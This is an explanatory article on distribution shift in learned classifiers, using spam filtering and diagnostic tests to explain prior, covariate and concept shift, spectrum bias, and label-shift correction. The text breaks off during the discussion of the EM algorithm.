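# Distribution shift and the changing relevance of features in learned classifiers

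## What makes a feature evidence, and what can change between training and use?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into "spam" or "legitimate". Engineers now usually have an algorithm fit the sorting rules to training data, which are examples whose classes people already know, rather than write the rules by hand. The algorithm uses features, which are measurable properties of an input such as whether a message contains a given word, and weights each feature by how well it separated the classes in the training data. To estimate how often the classifier will be wrong, developers hold back some of the labelled examples as test data and count its errors on them.

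Distribution shift is a difference between the population the training data came from, called the source, and the population the classifier is used on, called the target. Held-back test data usually come from the source, so a good score on them doesn't show that the classifier will work on the target. According to lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, detecting a shift requires comparing different data sets. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009) gave the problem one of its common names in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*. Their preface opens with a spam filter that took years to build, by which time the spam may have changed. They noted that textbook methods assume identical training and test distributions. When that assumption fails, a feature weight that is right for the source can be wrong for the target.

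### Evidence as a ratio

*A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) reports that a simple handwritten rule, looking for the word "click", caught 79.7% of the spam in Graham's collection, with 1.2% false positives (legitimate messages wrongly marked as spam). If 1.2% is the share of legitimate messages containing the word, his spam messages were about 66 times as likely as his legitimate ones to contain "click". This number is the word's likelihood ratio, p(w|spam) / p(w|legitimate), where w stands for the presence of the word and the bar means "given".

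How strongly a word counts as evidence depends on the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail, and hardly at all on how common it is. "The" turns up in nearly every message of both classes, so its ratio is close to 1 and seeing it barely changes the probability that a message is spam. "Madam" was rare even in Graham's spam, but it never occurred in his legitimate mail, so it counted heavily as evidence of spam.

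Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a likelihood ratio should move a belief. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

p(spam|w) / p(legitimate|w) = [p(spam) / p(legitimate)] × [p(w|spam) / p(w|legitimate)]

A class's prior is its share of the population, and its posterior is its probability once the features are known. Suppose half of all mail is spam. The prior odds are 1 to 1, and the word "click" raises them to 66 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. If only one message in ten is spam, the prior odds are 1 to 9, and the same word, with the same likelihood ratio, raises them to about 7 to 1, or 88%.

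### Graham's filter

Graham's statistical filter applied this idea to every word at once. He kept two collections of his own mail, about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. His program split each message into words, including the headers and the hidden formatting code, and counted every word in both collections. For each word it then computed

b = occurrences in spam / number of spam messages

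g = 2 × occurrences in legitimate mail / number of legitimate messages

word probability = b / (b + g)

The factor of 2 was a deliberate bias, which Graham settled on by trial and error, because losing a real message is much worse than reading a piece of spam. He ignored very rare words and capped the rest at 0.01 and 0.99, so that a word from only one of the collections could not count as certain proof. When a new message arrived, the program picked the fifteen words whose probabilities lay furthest from 0.5 and combined them:

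p₁p₂…pₙ / [p₁p₂…pₙ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)]

In Graham's mail, a message containing "sex" had a 0.97 probability of being spam, and one containing "sexy" had a 0.99 probability. With no other evidence, the probability for a message containing both is 0.9603 / (0.9603 + 0.0003), or 99.97%. The calculation is easier to follow in odds, where 0.97 is about 32 to 1, 0.99 is 99 to 1, and their product is about 3,200 to 1.

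The filter treated any message scoring above 0.9 as spam. Innocent words lowered the score, sometimes almost enough to let a spam through. One unusual spam contained "madam" and "promotion", at 0.99 each, but also "shortest" and "mandatory", at about 0.05 each, and its fifteen words had a combined score of 0.9027. Overall, Graham reported that the filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000, with no false positives.

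Graham meant these figures to describe only his own mail. He received many messages about the programming language Lisp and no spam that mentioned it, so the filter's word counts made "Lisp" strong evidence that a message was legitimate. He concluded that each user should have separate word probabilities, computed from that user's own mail.

The combining formula rests on two assumptions. One is that words occur independently within spam and within legitimate mail, so the presence of one word does not change the probability of another. Graham's companion note *Probability* gives the formula as the rule for "independent pieces of evidence", and this assumption is why classifiers of this type are called "naive" Bayes. Real text violates it constantly. Lecture notes from Georgia Tech point out that a spam containing "save" very likely contains "money" as well. If two words each have a likelihood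 ratio of 99 and always occur together, the second adds no information. With even priors, the correct odds are then 99 to 1, but the formula multiplies the ratios and returns 9,801 to 1. Graham remarked that few of his messages ended up with probabilities in the middle of the range, and such double counting is probably part of the reason.

The other assumption is that spam and legitimate mail are equally common. Tim Peters (2002), writing to the Python developers' mailing list within weeks of the essay, derived the formula from Bayes' rule and found that it omits the terms for p(spam) and p(legitimate), so it agrees with Bayes' rule only when p(spam) is 0.5. Graham builds this even prior into each word probability by dividing each count by the size of its own collection, which discards any information the sizes might give about the mix of mail. If one message in a hundred were spam, "sex"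 and "sexy" together would give odds of about 32 to 1 in favor of spam, or 97%, whereas the formula gives 99.97%.

Peters suspected that Graham's factor of 2 compensated for an inbox with twice as much legitimate mail as spam. It could do so only roughly, because a prior multiplies the odds once, while the factor halves the ratio of nearly every word and so can apply up to fifteen times in a single message.

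### Three kinds of shift

To say what can change between source and target, one needs the joint distribution p(x, y), the frequency of every combination of an input x and a label y. There are two ways to take it apart:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

We can describe a population of mail in two ways. We can draw a message from the general stream and ask how likely a message like that is to be spam, or we can pick a class and then draw a message from it. The two descriptions are equivalent for a single population, but they suggest holding different factors fixed when the population changes. The first suggests fixing the probability of spam given the message, and the second suggests fixing the distribution of messages within each class.

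In prior shift, which many authors call label shift, p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays fixed. For example, a user's address leaks to more spammers, and the same sorts of spam arrive in larger numbers. In covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays fixed. The user might take up online shopping and receive many more receipts, but any particular message would get the same label as before. In concept shift, p(y|x) itself changes, as when the user tires of a newsletter and starts marking as spam the same text they welcomed last year.

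A made-up mailbox of 1,000 messages, with "click" as the only feature, shows how the three differ.

| Population | "Click", spam | "Click", legitimate | No "click", spam | No "click", legitimate | Spam among "click" messages | "Click" among spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 80% | 80% |
| Prior shift | 160 | 160 | 40 | 640 | 50% | 80% |
| Covariate shift | 160 | 40 | 160 | 640 | 80% | 50% |
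| Concept shift | 200 | 300 | 100 | 400 | 40% | 67% |

Prior shift also changes p(y|x), from 80% to 50% for messages with "click", so a change in p(y|x) is not enough to diagnose concept shift. When only the class proportions change, the posterior odds of spam change by the same factor for every message, which makes prior shift comparatively easy to correct. In this example the factor is 1/4, so the odds fall from 4:1 to 1:1 for messages with "click" and from 1:4 to 1:16 for those without it. Concept shift need not change the odds by the same factor for every message. In the last row, it halves the share of spam among "click" messages and leaves the share among other messages unchanged.

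Papers use the names for these shifts inconsistently. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) collected the definitions then in use. Some papers called any shift "concept drift", and one definition of covariate shift required p(y|x) to change, the reverse of the usual meaning. The 2012 paper's proposed convention is close to the one above, but its definition of concept shift is stricter and requires p(x) or p(y) to stay fixed. Its closing summary contradicts its formal definition by describing prior shift as a change in p(y) with p(y|x) fixed. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) defines label shift in the same way. But if p(y|x) is fixed, the share of spam can change only if the mix of messages changes, so label shift defined this way is a case of covariate shift.

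The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still uses the three-way division for today's large models, but it is doubtful how often a real-world shift belongs to only one kind. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought that shifts in both factors at once were rarer than the pure kinds, and too hard to solve. Their claim about rarity is hard to reconcile with their own remarks on spam, where an opponent rewrites messages to get past the filter and can introduce any kind of shift.

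More recent theory addresses some of the mixtures. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, studies the case where the frequency of each pair (x, y) in the target equals its frequency in the source multiplied by one factor that depends only on x and another that depends only on y. Any such shift amounts to a prior shift followed by a covariate shift. This covers the user who gets more spam and also takes up shopping, but not every concept shift. Unlabelled messages from the target are not enough to determine the two factors without further assumptions. Tasche writes that meaningful prediction of the target's labels is not feasible without any assumption about the kind of shift.

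### Which came first, the label or the text

The data alone often can't determine which assumption to make, so someone has to choose one. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) proposes looking at what causes what. It assumes that the process turning a cause into its effect is independent of how often each cause occurs, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other.

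In causal prediction, the input is the cause and the label is the effect. A change in p(x) then gives no reason to think p(y|x) has changed, and a change in p(x) alone is called covariate shift. Anticausal prediction infers a cause from its effect. In handwriting recognition, for example, a person's intention to write a 7 guides the hand that produces the image, so the label causes the input. If people begin to write more 7s, the shapes of their 7s need not change. The natural assumption is then prior shift, in which p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. Medical diagnosis usually has the same structure, since diseases cause symptoms.

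The premise is plausible for natural mechanisms but less so for people, who adjust their behavior to their audience. Even if p(y|x) is stable, an old classifier may need to change. Schölkopf and colleagues caution that a rule fitted to finite data may be accurate only where the source data had plenty of examples.

They tested a related prediction, that if the premise holds, extra unlabelled inputs should help in anticausal problems but not in causal ones, where p(x) carries no information about p(y|x). They re-analysed published regression results and found that unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven data sets they judged anticausal (p = 0.016), with no significant gain on nine causal ones (p = 0.65). The samples are small, and the researchers classified the data sets themselves. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) reviewed more than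 100 published results on learning from unlabelled text and 30 on moving a model to a new domain, and found them consistent with the same account. These results are decent support for the idea that causal direction matters, but they don't show which shift a particular mailbox will undergo.

For text, the causal direction can depend on who supplied the labels. Jin and colleagues classify review sentiment as anticausal because the writer's opinion produced the words. Intent classification is anticausal if the author states the intent before writing, and causal if other people label the text afterwards.

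Spam has the same ambiguity, and Graham's essay contains both versions. He proposes to define spam as unsolicited automated email, which depends on how the sender produced the message. Under this definition, the text follows from the sender's purpose, so prior shift is the natural assumption. But the labels in his scheme come from a "delete-as-spam" button, and he sees an advantage in letting users decide for themselves what spam is. A reader's judgement follows from the text, which makes covariate shift the natural assumption.

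For many messages, the choice between assuming covariate shift and assuming prior shift makes no difference. The online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, in *Environment and Distribution Shift*, points out that if the input fully determines the label, the covariate shift assumption holds even where the label caused the input. A message that is certain to be spam remains so however much spam is about. The choice matters for doubtful messages, such as an invoice from an unfamiliar company. If the share of spam in the inbox doubles, the invoice becomes more likely to be spam under prior shift, but its probability of being spam stays the same under covariate shift.

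## Why does the same feature count differently in different populations?

The word "prescription" might be strong evidence of spam in one mailbox and almost no evidence in another. Suppose it occurs in 20% of an office worker's spam and 0.2% of her legitimate mail, so its likelihood ratio is 100. That ratio and what she should conclude from it depend on how much spam she gets, what her legitimate correspondents write about, what another filter has already removed, and whose mail was counted.

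### A different prior

As with "click" in Graham's mail, the same ratio leads to different conclusions under different priors. A message containing "prescription" has a 99% probability of being spam if half the office worker's mail is spam. If only 1% of the mail is spam, the probability is about 50%, because the word then occurs in about 20 spam messages and 20 legitimate ones in every 10,000.

In a medical example from *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market*, 82% of a test's positive results are correct when half the people tested have the condition, but only 19% are correct when 5% have it.

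Graham (2003), in *Better Bayesian Filtering*, explained that he left priors out of his spam filter because the proportion of spam in his mail varied so much by day, and even by hour, that an overall figure seemed worthless. He expected a prior to help where the proportion was consistently very high or, especially, very low, though doing it properly would mean tracking the proportion by time of day. Omitting the prior is reasonable when about half the mail is spam. Going from 30% spam to 70% multiplies the odds that a message is spam by about 5, which matters little if its words already give odds of thousands to one. But when only 1% of mail is spam, assuming an even split overstates the odds by a factor of 99.

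The prior also affects how useful a word is on average. The usual measure is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about the label from learning whether the word is present:

I(W; Y) = Σ p(w, y) log₂ [p(w, y) / (p(w) p(y))]

The sum covers the four combinations of word present or absent and spam or legitimate. For "prescription" in the office worker's mail, the sum is 0.10 bits when half the mail is spam and 0.01 bits when 1% is. Most of the drop occurs because there is less uncertainty to remove. The uncertainty about each label is 1 bit when half the mail is spam and only 0.08 bits when 1% is, so the word removes about a tenth of it in both cases.

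### A different mix of messages within a class

A hypothetical pharmacist receives the same spam, 20% of which contains "prescription", but 25% of her legitimate mail contains the word too. The likelihood ratio drops to 0.8. If half her mail is spam, a message containing the word has a 44% probability of being spam, so the word is now weak evidence that a message is legitimate.

The pharmacist and the office worker might agree about the label of every message. If they do, p(y|x) is the same for both when the input x is the whole message, so the difference between their mailboxes is a covariate shift. The probability of spam given one word still differs, because it is an average over all the messages that contain the word, and those messages differ between the mailboxes. A classifier that uses only single words as features can therefore need different weights for each mailbox, even though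 the two people agree on every label.

A shared filter would work badly for the pharmacist. Suppose a company trains one on the mail of 99 such office workers and the pharmacist, who all get the same amount of mail. "Prescription" then occurs in 0.45% of the combined legitimate mail, and its ratio is about 45. The filter therefore treats the word as strong evidence of spam, and more than half of the legitimate messages containing it are the pharmacist's.

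Graham, a programmer, had the opposite problem. He found it hard to catch spam from companies offering contract programming, because it used many of the same words as his legitimate mail. One spam that got past his first filter contained "perl" and "python", each with a spam probability of 0.01 in his mail, and he noted that both words would be neutral for an average user. In the month ending January 10, 2003, he received about 1,750 spams and his improved filter missed four, two of them because they happened to use words common in his legitimate mail.

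His legitimate mail could change too. In the same month, the filter wrongly caught newsletters from two companies he had bought from. Both companies had just switched to commercial email senders, which made the newsletters' headers and text look much more like spam.

The opinion a word expresses also depends on the topic. Turney (2002), in *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?*, noted that "unpredictable" could be a complaint about a car's steering but praise for a film's plot. He gave this as an example and did not measure how often such changes occur. A later paper, *Measuring Praise and Criticism*, allows that the word may be neutral rather than positive in a film review.

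Turney's experiment gives some indirect evidence. His program used a web search engine to count how often a two-word phrase appeared near "excellent" and near "poor", and corrected for how common those two words were. Each phrase's score was the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, estimated from web pages on every subject. The program classified a review as favorable if the average score of its phrases was positive. On 410 reviews from the website Epinions, it correctly classified 84% of car reviews, 80% of bank reviews, 71% of travel reviews and 66% of film reviews.

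Film reviews seem to have been difficult to classify partly because a reviewer can describe unpleasant things in a film they enjoyed. One five-star review of *The Matrix* praised a character for seeming "more evil". That phrase scored −4.38, meaning it was much more strongly associated with "poor" than with "excellent". Turney thought the score was appropriate for the phrase, although an evil character does not make a film bad.

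The program misclassified favorable film reviews as unfavorable more often than the reverse, so Turney tried adding a constant to every film review's score, but this did not improve accuracy. Adding a constant to a logarithmic score is the same kind of adjustment as changing the prior, and it can't correct phrase ratios that are wrong for films. The evidence is thin because the reviews covered only two films and two car models.

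### After another filter

Now put the office worker's filter behind one that her email provider runs. Suppose the provider's filter deletes 95% of the spam containing "prescription", 50% of all other spam, and no legitimate mail. These are the invented figures for every 1,000 spam messages sent to her:

| | Spam with "prescription" | Spam without it | Share of spam with it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
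| Before the provider's filter | 200 | 800 | 20% | 100 |
| After the provider's filter | 10 | 400 | 2.4% | 12 |

The provider has already removed most of the spam containing the word, so the word is weaker evidence of spam in the mail that reaches the office worker. If she trained her own filter on unscreened mail and then ran it behind the provider's, it would overstate the word's ratio by a factor of eight. It would also assume too much spam, since the provider removes 590 of every 1,000 spam messages. If the provider deleted 99.8% of the spam containing the word, the ratio would be 0.5, and "prescription" would be evidence of legitimate mail.

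The same mistake is possible in the other direction. A filter trained on mail that the provider had already filtered would give the word a ratio of 12, and would underrate it if the provider switched its own filter off. Graham thought network-level filters might stop all the spam from companies that claimed their recipients had signed up. Personal filters behind them would then have few examples of such spam to learn from.

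One of Graham's false positives resulted from an unusual kind of selection. He had pretended to be a customer and written to Virtumundo, a bulk email company, and his filter caught the reply because of its headers. He doubted that this was a real false positive because he got the email only through his work writing about spam filtering.

### Medical tests and the patients who take them

Medicine has much more data on how likelihood ratios vary, because medical researchers describe a test by the same two frequencies. Sensitivity, the share of people with a disease who test positive, corresponds to p(w|spam). Specificity, the share of people without the disease who test negative, corresponds to 1 − p(w|legitimate). The likelihood ratio of a positive result is sensitivity / (1 − specificity).

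According to the traditional view, sensitivity and specificity are properties of the test. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) wrote that for tests with two possible outcomes, they "are fixed". *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a more recent primer, still tells readers to treat them as stable for all practical purposes and leaves the exceptions as an advanced topic. The argument for this view is sound. Researchers calculate sensitivity only among people with the disease, so adding more people with the same disease can't change it. In terms of distribution shift, the traditional view assumes that populations differ by prior shift, with p(x|y) fixed.

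Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, asked why many tests had proved worthless after an optimistic introduction. One reason was that the studies had included too narrow a range of patients, both with and without the disease. The paper's examples included the test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein whose level in the blood rises in many cancers.

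Later figures for that protein show how much the choice of patients can matter. *CEA Monitoring in Colorectal Cancer* cites a study of 358 patients who came for colon cancer surgery. The protein was above the usual threshold in 4% of patients with stage I cancer, 25% at stage II, 44% at stage III and 65% at stage IV. If 5% of people without cancer are also above the threshold, the likelihood ratio is 13 for stage IV and 0.8 for stage I. The 5% is slightly high, since more than 95% of the 1,020 people in a separate study at prevention clinics were below the threshold. A test that looked useful in a study of mainly advanced cases would therefore be nearly useless to a doctor hoping to catch cancer early.

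Ransohoff and Feinstein's point became known as spectrum bias, or the spectrum effect. *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992) reports a direct check on 366 patients with suspected urinary tract infections. Before the results came back, clinicians estimated each patient's probability of infection from the symptoms. The dipstick test detected 92% of infections in patients whose estimated probability was above 50%, but only 56% in the rest. The 56% figure is very imprecise, but the upper end of its confidence interval (79%) is still below the lower end of the interval for the 92% figure (82%).

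In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain how the same test can perform differently in different populations. Many diseases are defined by a cut-off on a continuous quantity, such as blood glucose, and every measurement has some error. People close to the cut-off are the most likely to be put on the wrong side of it, so a test makes more mistakes in a population with many borderline people. In a simulation, the researchers moved the population's average while keeping the cut-off fixed. As the disease became rarer, sensitivity fell, specificity rose, and the likelihood ratios changed tenfold.

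They also cite an exercise test for coronary artery disease whose likelihood ratio for a positive result was 3.8 in patients with higher blood pressure and 17.0 in those with lower blood pressure. In spam filtering, Graham was unsure whether to classify messages as spam if they reached him because of a typo in the address or because the sender had mistaken him for someone else.

Selection also contributes, because general practitioners tend to test people who already have symptoms or risk factors. The healthy people they test therefore resemble patients more than healthy people in general do. Usher-Smith and colleagues conclude that a test designed for screening the whole population will have lower specificity and higher sensitivity when doctors use it on this selected group. The selection resembles the email provider's filter, except that it changes the mix of people in both classes.

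Correcting for the prior would not be enough in these cases. In a hypothetical example from the same article, a doctor finds two evaluations of one test for bacterial infection. One compared infected hospital patients with patients from an orthopedic clinic and reported 97% for both sensitivity and specificity. The other tested the general population and reported 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity. The doctor expects 10% of his patients to have the infection. With that prior, a positive result means a 78% probability of infection according to the first evaluation and 50% according to the second.

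Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, looked for the effect across 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses. They divided the studies in each meta-analysis into quarters by disease prevalence. In the highest quarter, the odds of correctly identifying a person with the disease were 1.47 times those in the lowest, and the odds of correctly identifying a person without it were 0.47 times those in the lowest. A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in the lowest quarter would therefore have about 85% and 81% in the highest, and its likelihood ratio for a positive result would fall from 8 to 4.5. Earlier research on 23 meta-analyses also found lower specificity at higher prevalence, but no consistent pattern for sensitivity. Murad and colleagues suggest that the earlier work may have been too small to detect one.

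This is strong evidence that sensitivity and specificity vary between populations, but weaker evidence about why. Murad and colleagues think prevalence may be a proxy for the severity of disease, but they could not test this properly because only 14 of the 92 systematic reviews that supplied their data discussed the range of patients. Errors in the reference diagnosis and differences in the cut-off may also contribute. If prevalence changed alone, sensitivity and specificity would stay the same, as the traditional view holds. In practice, places with more disease tend to have different kinds of patients too, and a mailbox with more spam may likewise have different kinds of spam.

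### Pooled mailboxes

Mixing two populations can even reverse which class a feature is evidence for. Suppose a company has two types of email account. Type A accounts are addresses it publishes on its website, which attract a lot of spam. Type B accounts are its employees' private addresses. The feature is a greeting that doesn't name the recipient, such as "Dear Sir".

| Accounts | Spam | Spam with the greeting | Legitimate | Legitimate with the greeting | Likelihood ratio |
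|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 900 | 720 (80%) | 100 | 90 (90%) | 0.89 |
| Type B | 100 | 10 (10%) | 900 | 180 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Both | 1,000 | 730 (73%) | 1,000 | 270 (27%) | 2.70 |

Within each type of account, the greeting is more common in legitimate mail, but in the combined mail it is more common in spam. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because the published addresses receive most of the spam and most of the impersonal greetings, which come from both spammers and customers. In the combined mail, the greeting mainly indicates the type of account, which predicts spam well.

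The combined ratio of 2.7 is correct for a classifier that has no information about account type, as long as the mix of accounts stays the same. A classifier that has this information should use the ratio for each account's type. The combined ratio is wrong when applied to a different mix. For type B accounts alone, it is more than five times too high and favors the wrong class.

The reversal depends on the class proportions. If each type of account received 500 spam and 500 legitimate messages, and the greeting's frequency within each class of each type stayed the same, the greeting would occur in 45% of the combined spam and 55% of the combined legitimate mail. So a pure prior shift within each type of account can reverse the combined ratio. A company that looked only at the combined mail would see p(x|y) change and wrongly rule out prior shift as the cause.

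Splitting the data avoids this problem but leaves fewer examples for each part. Graham faced the same tradeoff with his features. His first filter treated every occurrence of "free" alike and gave it a spam probability of 0.76. When he counted words in the subject line separately, "free" had a probability of 0.98 there (odds of about 45 to 1) and only 0.65 in the body (about 2 to 1). He also began to preserve capital letters and exclamation points, and "free!!" had a probability of 0.9999.

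These changes increased the number of distinct words from about 23,000 to 187,000, so the filter more often encountered a version of a word it had never counted. It then tried less specific versions, such as the same word without the exclamation points, and used the one with the probability furthest from 0.5. The finer distinctions also caused a new error, in which the filter marked as spam a legitimate message from Egypt that was written entirely in capitals and resembled a Nigerian scam. Graham concluded that writing in capitals is one feature of a message, and that his filter should not have counted it again for each word.

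### Feature selection and importance scores

Engineers often rank features and discard the weaker ones, a step called feature selection. The ranking can change with the population even when every likelihood ratio stays the same. If "offer" occurs in 60% of the office worker's spam and 20% of her legitimate mail, it has higher mutual information than "prescription" when half her mail is spam, at 0.12 bits against 0.10. When 1% is spam, "prescription" has the higher value, at 0.010 bits against 0.005, because "offer" now occurs in 33 legitimate messages for every spam message that contains it. For the pharmacist, the mutual information of "prescription" is only 0.003 bits when half the mail is spam.

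A discarded feature may be needed later. If the office worker's engineer chose words from mail that the provider had already screened, the list might not include "prescription". If the provider later changed its filter, the classifier would have no weight for that word, and adjusting the other weights would not add one.

Importance scores, which analysts use to describe what a trained classifier relies on, also depend on the population. One common score, permutation importance, is the drop in accuracy when an analyst shuffles a feature's values among the test messages. A classifier might mark every message with an impersonal greeting as spam and be right 73% of the time, both on the company's combined mail and on either type of account alone. Shuffling the greeting across the combined mail reduces accuracy to 50%, a score of 23 percentage points. Shuffling it within either type of account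 raises accuracy to about 75%, so the score is slightly negative.

The score also depends on what else the classifier uses. A classifier that marks all mail to type A accounts as spam and all mail to type B accounts as legitimate classifies 90% of the combined mail correctly. Adding the greeting as a feature would not improve any of its decisions, because most type A messages are spam and most type B messages are legitimate whether or not they contain the greeting.

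Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend developing and evaluating medical tests on data from the population where doctors will use them. The equivalent for a classifier is to calculate importance scores on messages from the target population, which requires some labelled examples. Without these, Murad and colleagues' advice to clinicians is still useful. They suggest comparing the prevalence of the disease in one's own setting with that in the published studies, and treating a large difference as a warning that the sensitivity and specificity may not carry over.

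## What if only the proportions of the classes change?

Under prior shift, the share of spam changes and nothing else does. An engineer can then correct a classifier's probabilities with one multiplication per class, without retraining it. The correction requires the share of spam in the target mail. There are ways to estimate this share from unlabelled mail, but they assume prior shift, as the correction does.

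### Correcting the probabilities

Let pₛ stand for probabilities in the source and pₜ for probabilities in the target. Bayes' rule holds in each:

pₛ(y|x) = p(x|y) pₛ(y) / pₛ(x)

pₜ(y|x) = p(x|y) pₜ(y) / pₜ(x)

Under prior shift, p(x|y) is the same in both, so dividing the second equation by the first removes it:

pₜ(y|x) = pₛ(y|x) × [pₜ(y) / pₛ(y)] × [pₛ(x) / pₜ(x)]

The last factor is the same for every class, so its value isn't needed. It is enough to multiply each class's posterior by its target prior divided by its source prior, then divide the results by their sum so that they add up to 1.

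Suppose a filter learned from mail that was half spam, and it gives a message a 90% probability of being spam. In an account where only 10% of mail is spam, multiplying each class's probability by its new proportion and dividing by its old one gives 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.18 for spam and 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.18 for legitimate mail. These are equal, so the corrected probability of spam is 50%.

The source prior comes from the training data, whose class proportions may not match those of any real population. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, gave the example of case-control studies, in which researchers decide how many ill and healthy people to include. Graham's two equal collections of mail are similar. Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, credits the correction formula to Saerens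 and colleagues and to a 2001 paper by Elkan on cost-sensitive learning, in which some mistakes count as worse than others.

### Thresholds and the cost of mistakes

The correction multiplies the odds of spam by the same number for every message (1/9 in the example), so it keeps the messages in the same order but changes which ones fall above a fixed threshold. Graham's filter treated messages as spam if they scored above 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If the share of spam falls from 50% to 10%, a message that scores exactly 0.9 is as likely to be legitimate as spam. For a 90% probability of spam, the uncorrected score would have to be 0.988, or odds of 81 to 1. If the share rose to 90% instead, an uncorrected score of 0.5 would be enough.

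The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a message has probability p of being spam, deleting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of losing a legitimate message. Delivering it has an expected cost of p times the cost of reading a spam. Deleting is therefore cheaper when the odds of spam exceed the ratio of the two costs. For a user who thinks losing a real message is nine times as bad as reading a spam, the threshold is 0.9. In terms of the likelihood ratio, the filter should delete a message when

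p(x|spam) / p(x|legitimate) > [cost of losing a real message / cost of reading a spam] × [p(legitimate) / p(spam)]

The costs and the prior affect the decision only through their product, so ignoring a change in one has the same effect as getting the other wrong. If this user's spam drops from 50% to 10% of mail and the filter keeps its old scores and threshold, it will behave as if losing a real message were no worse than reading one spam.

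### Estimating the share of spam from the filter's own decisions

An obvious estimate of the new prior, the share of new mail that the old filter flags, can be badly wrong. Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, discusses this method under the name "classify & count". Suppose a filter catches 95% of spam and wrongly flags 2% of legitimate mail. If 20% of the mail is spam, it flags 20.6% of messages, which is close. If 1% is spam, it flags 2.9%, nearly three times the true share, because most flagged messages are legitimate.

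The error rates needed to correct the count are available from labelled source data. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, call their version of this correction black-box shift estimation, since it uses only the classifier's outputs. Under prior shift, the filter catches the same fraction of spam and wrongly flags the same fraction of legitimate mail in both populations. The share of mail flagged is then

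flagged = 0.95 × spam share + 0.02 × (1 − spam share)

If the filter flags 20.6% of the new mail, the spam share is (0.206 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02) = 0.186 / 0.93 = 20%.

With more than two classes, the same reasoning gives a set of linear equations. Let C be the confusion matrix, a table whose entry in row i and column j is the fraction of source examples that belong to class j and that the classifier assigns to class i. Let μ be the list of fractions of target examples assigned to each class. Then

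μ = C w, so w = C⁻¹ μ

where w lists the importance weights pₜ(y) / pₛ(y). If half the source mail was spam, the example gives weights of 0.4 for spam and 1.6 for legitimate mail. Multiplying each by the source prior of 0.5 recovers shares of 20% and 80%.

Lipton and colleagues proved that the estimate converges to the truth as the samples grow if there is prior shift, every class in the target occurs in the source, and the confusion matrix is invertible. With two classes, the last condition only requires the filter to flag spam and legitimate mail at different rates. These conditions can hold even if the classifier is biased, inaccurate or badly calibrated.

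A poor classifier still makes the estimate noisy. If a filter caught 30% of spam and flagged 20% of legitimate mail, the denominator would be 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the share flagged would become an error of ten points in the share of spam. The general error bound has the same feature. With high probability, for a large enough source sample,

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (K / σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

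where ŵ is the estimate of w, n is the number of labelled source examples used to measure the confusion matrix, m is the number of unlabelled target examples, k is the number of classes and K is a constant. The quantity σ, the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, measures how well the classifier separates the classes and is zero if it cannot tell some of them apart.

Sampling error can also produce impossible answers. If the first filter happened to flag only 1% of a small batch, the formula would give a spam share of −1.1%. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero. After submitting their paper, they found that epidemiologists had used a similar estimator in 1966 to compare screening tests.

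### Expectation-maximisation

Counting flagged messages ignores how confident the filter was about each one. Saerens and colleagues used the probabilities themselves, in a procedure called expectation-maximisation (EM). According to Saerens and Decaestecker (2022), in *The old EM algorithm for quantification learning*, the work began with a problem in remote sensing, classifying the pixels of images by land cover. The procedure has four steps:

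1. Take the source prior as a first guess at the target prior.
2. Use the guess to correct the posterior of every target example, with the formula above.
3. Average the corrected posteriors. This average is the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

The "click" mailbox from the first section is a small test case. In the source, half the mail was spam, and the probability of spam was 80% for messages with "click" and 20% for messages without it. In the prior-shift example, 320 of 1,000 new messages contain the word, and the true share of spam is 20%.

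| Round | Guess at spam share | Corrected probability with "click" | Corrected probability without "click" | New guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 20% | 39.2% |
| 2 | 39.2% | 72.1% | 13.9% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 32.5% | 65.8% | 10.7% | 28.4% |

In the first round, the new guess is 0.32 × 80% + 0.68 × 20% = 39.2%. After ten rounds it is 20.8%, and it eventually settles at 20%. At that value, the expected share of messages with "click" is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20% = 32%, which matches the share in the mailbox.

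In general, the procedure looks for the prior that makes the observed target inputs most probable, which means maximising

Σₓ log Σᵧ pₛ(y|x) pₜ(y) / pₛ(y)

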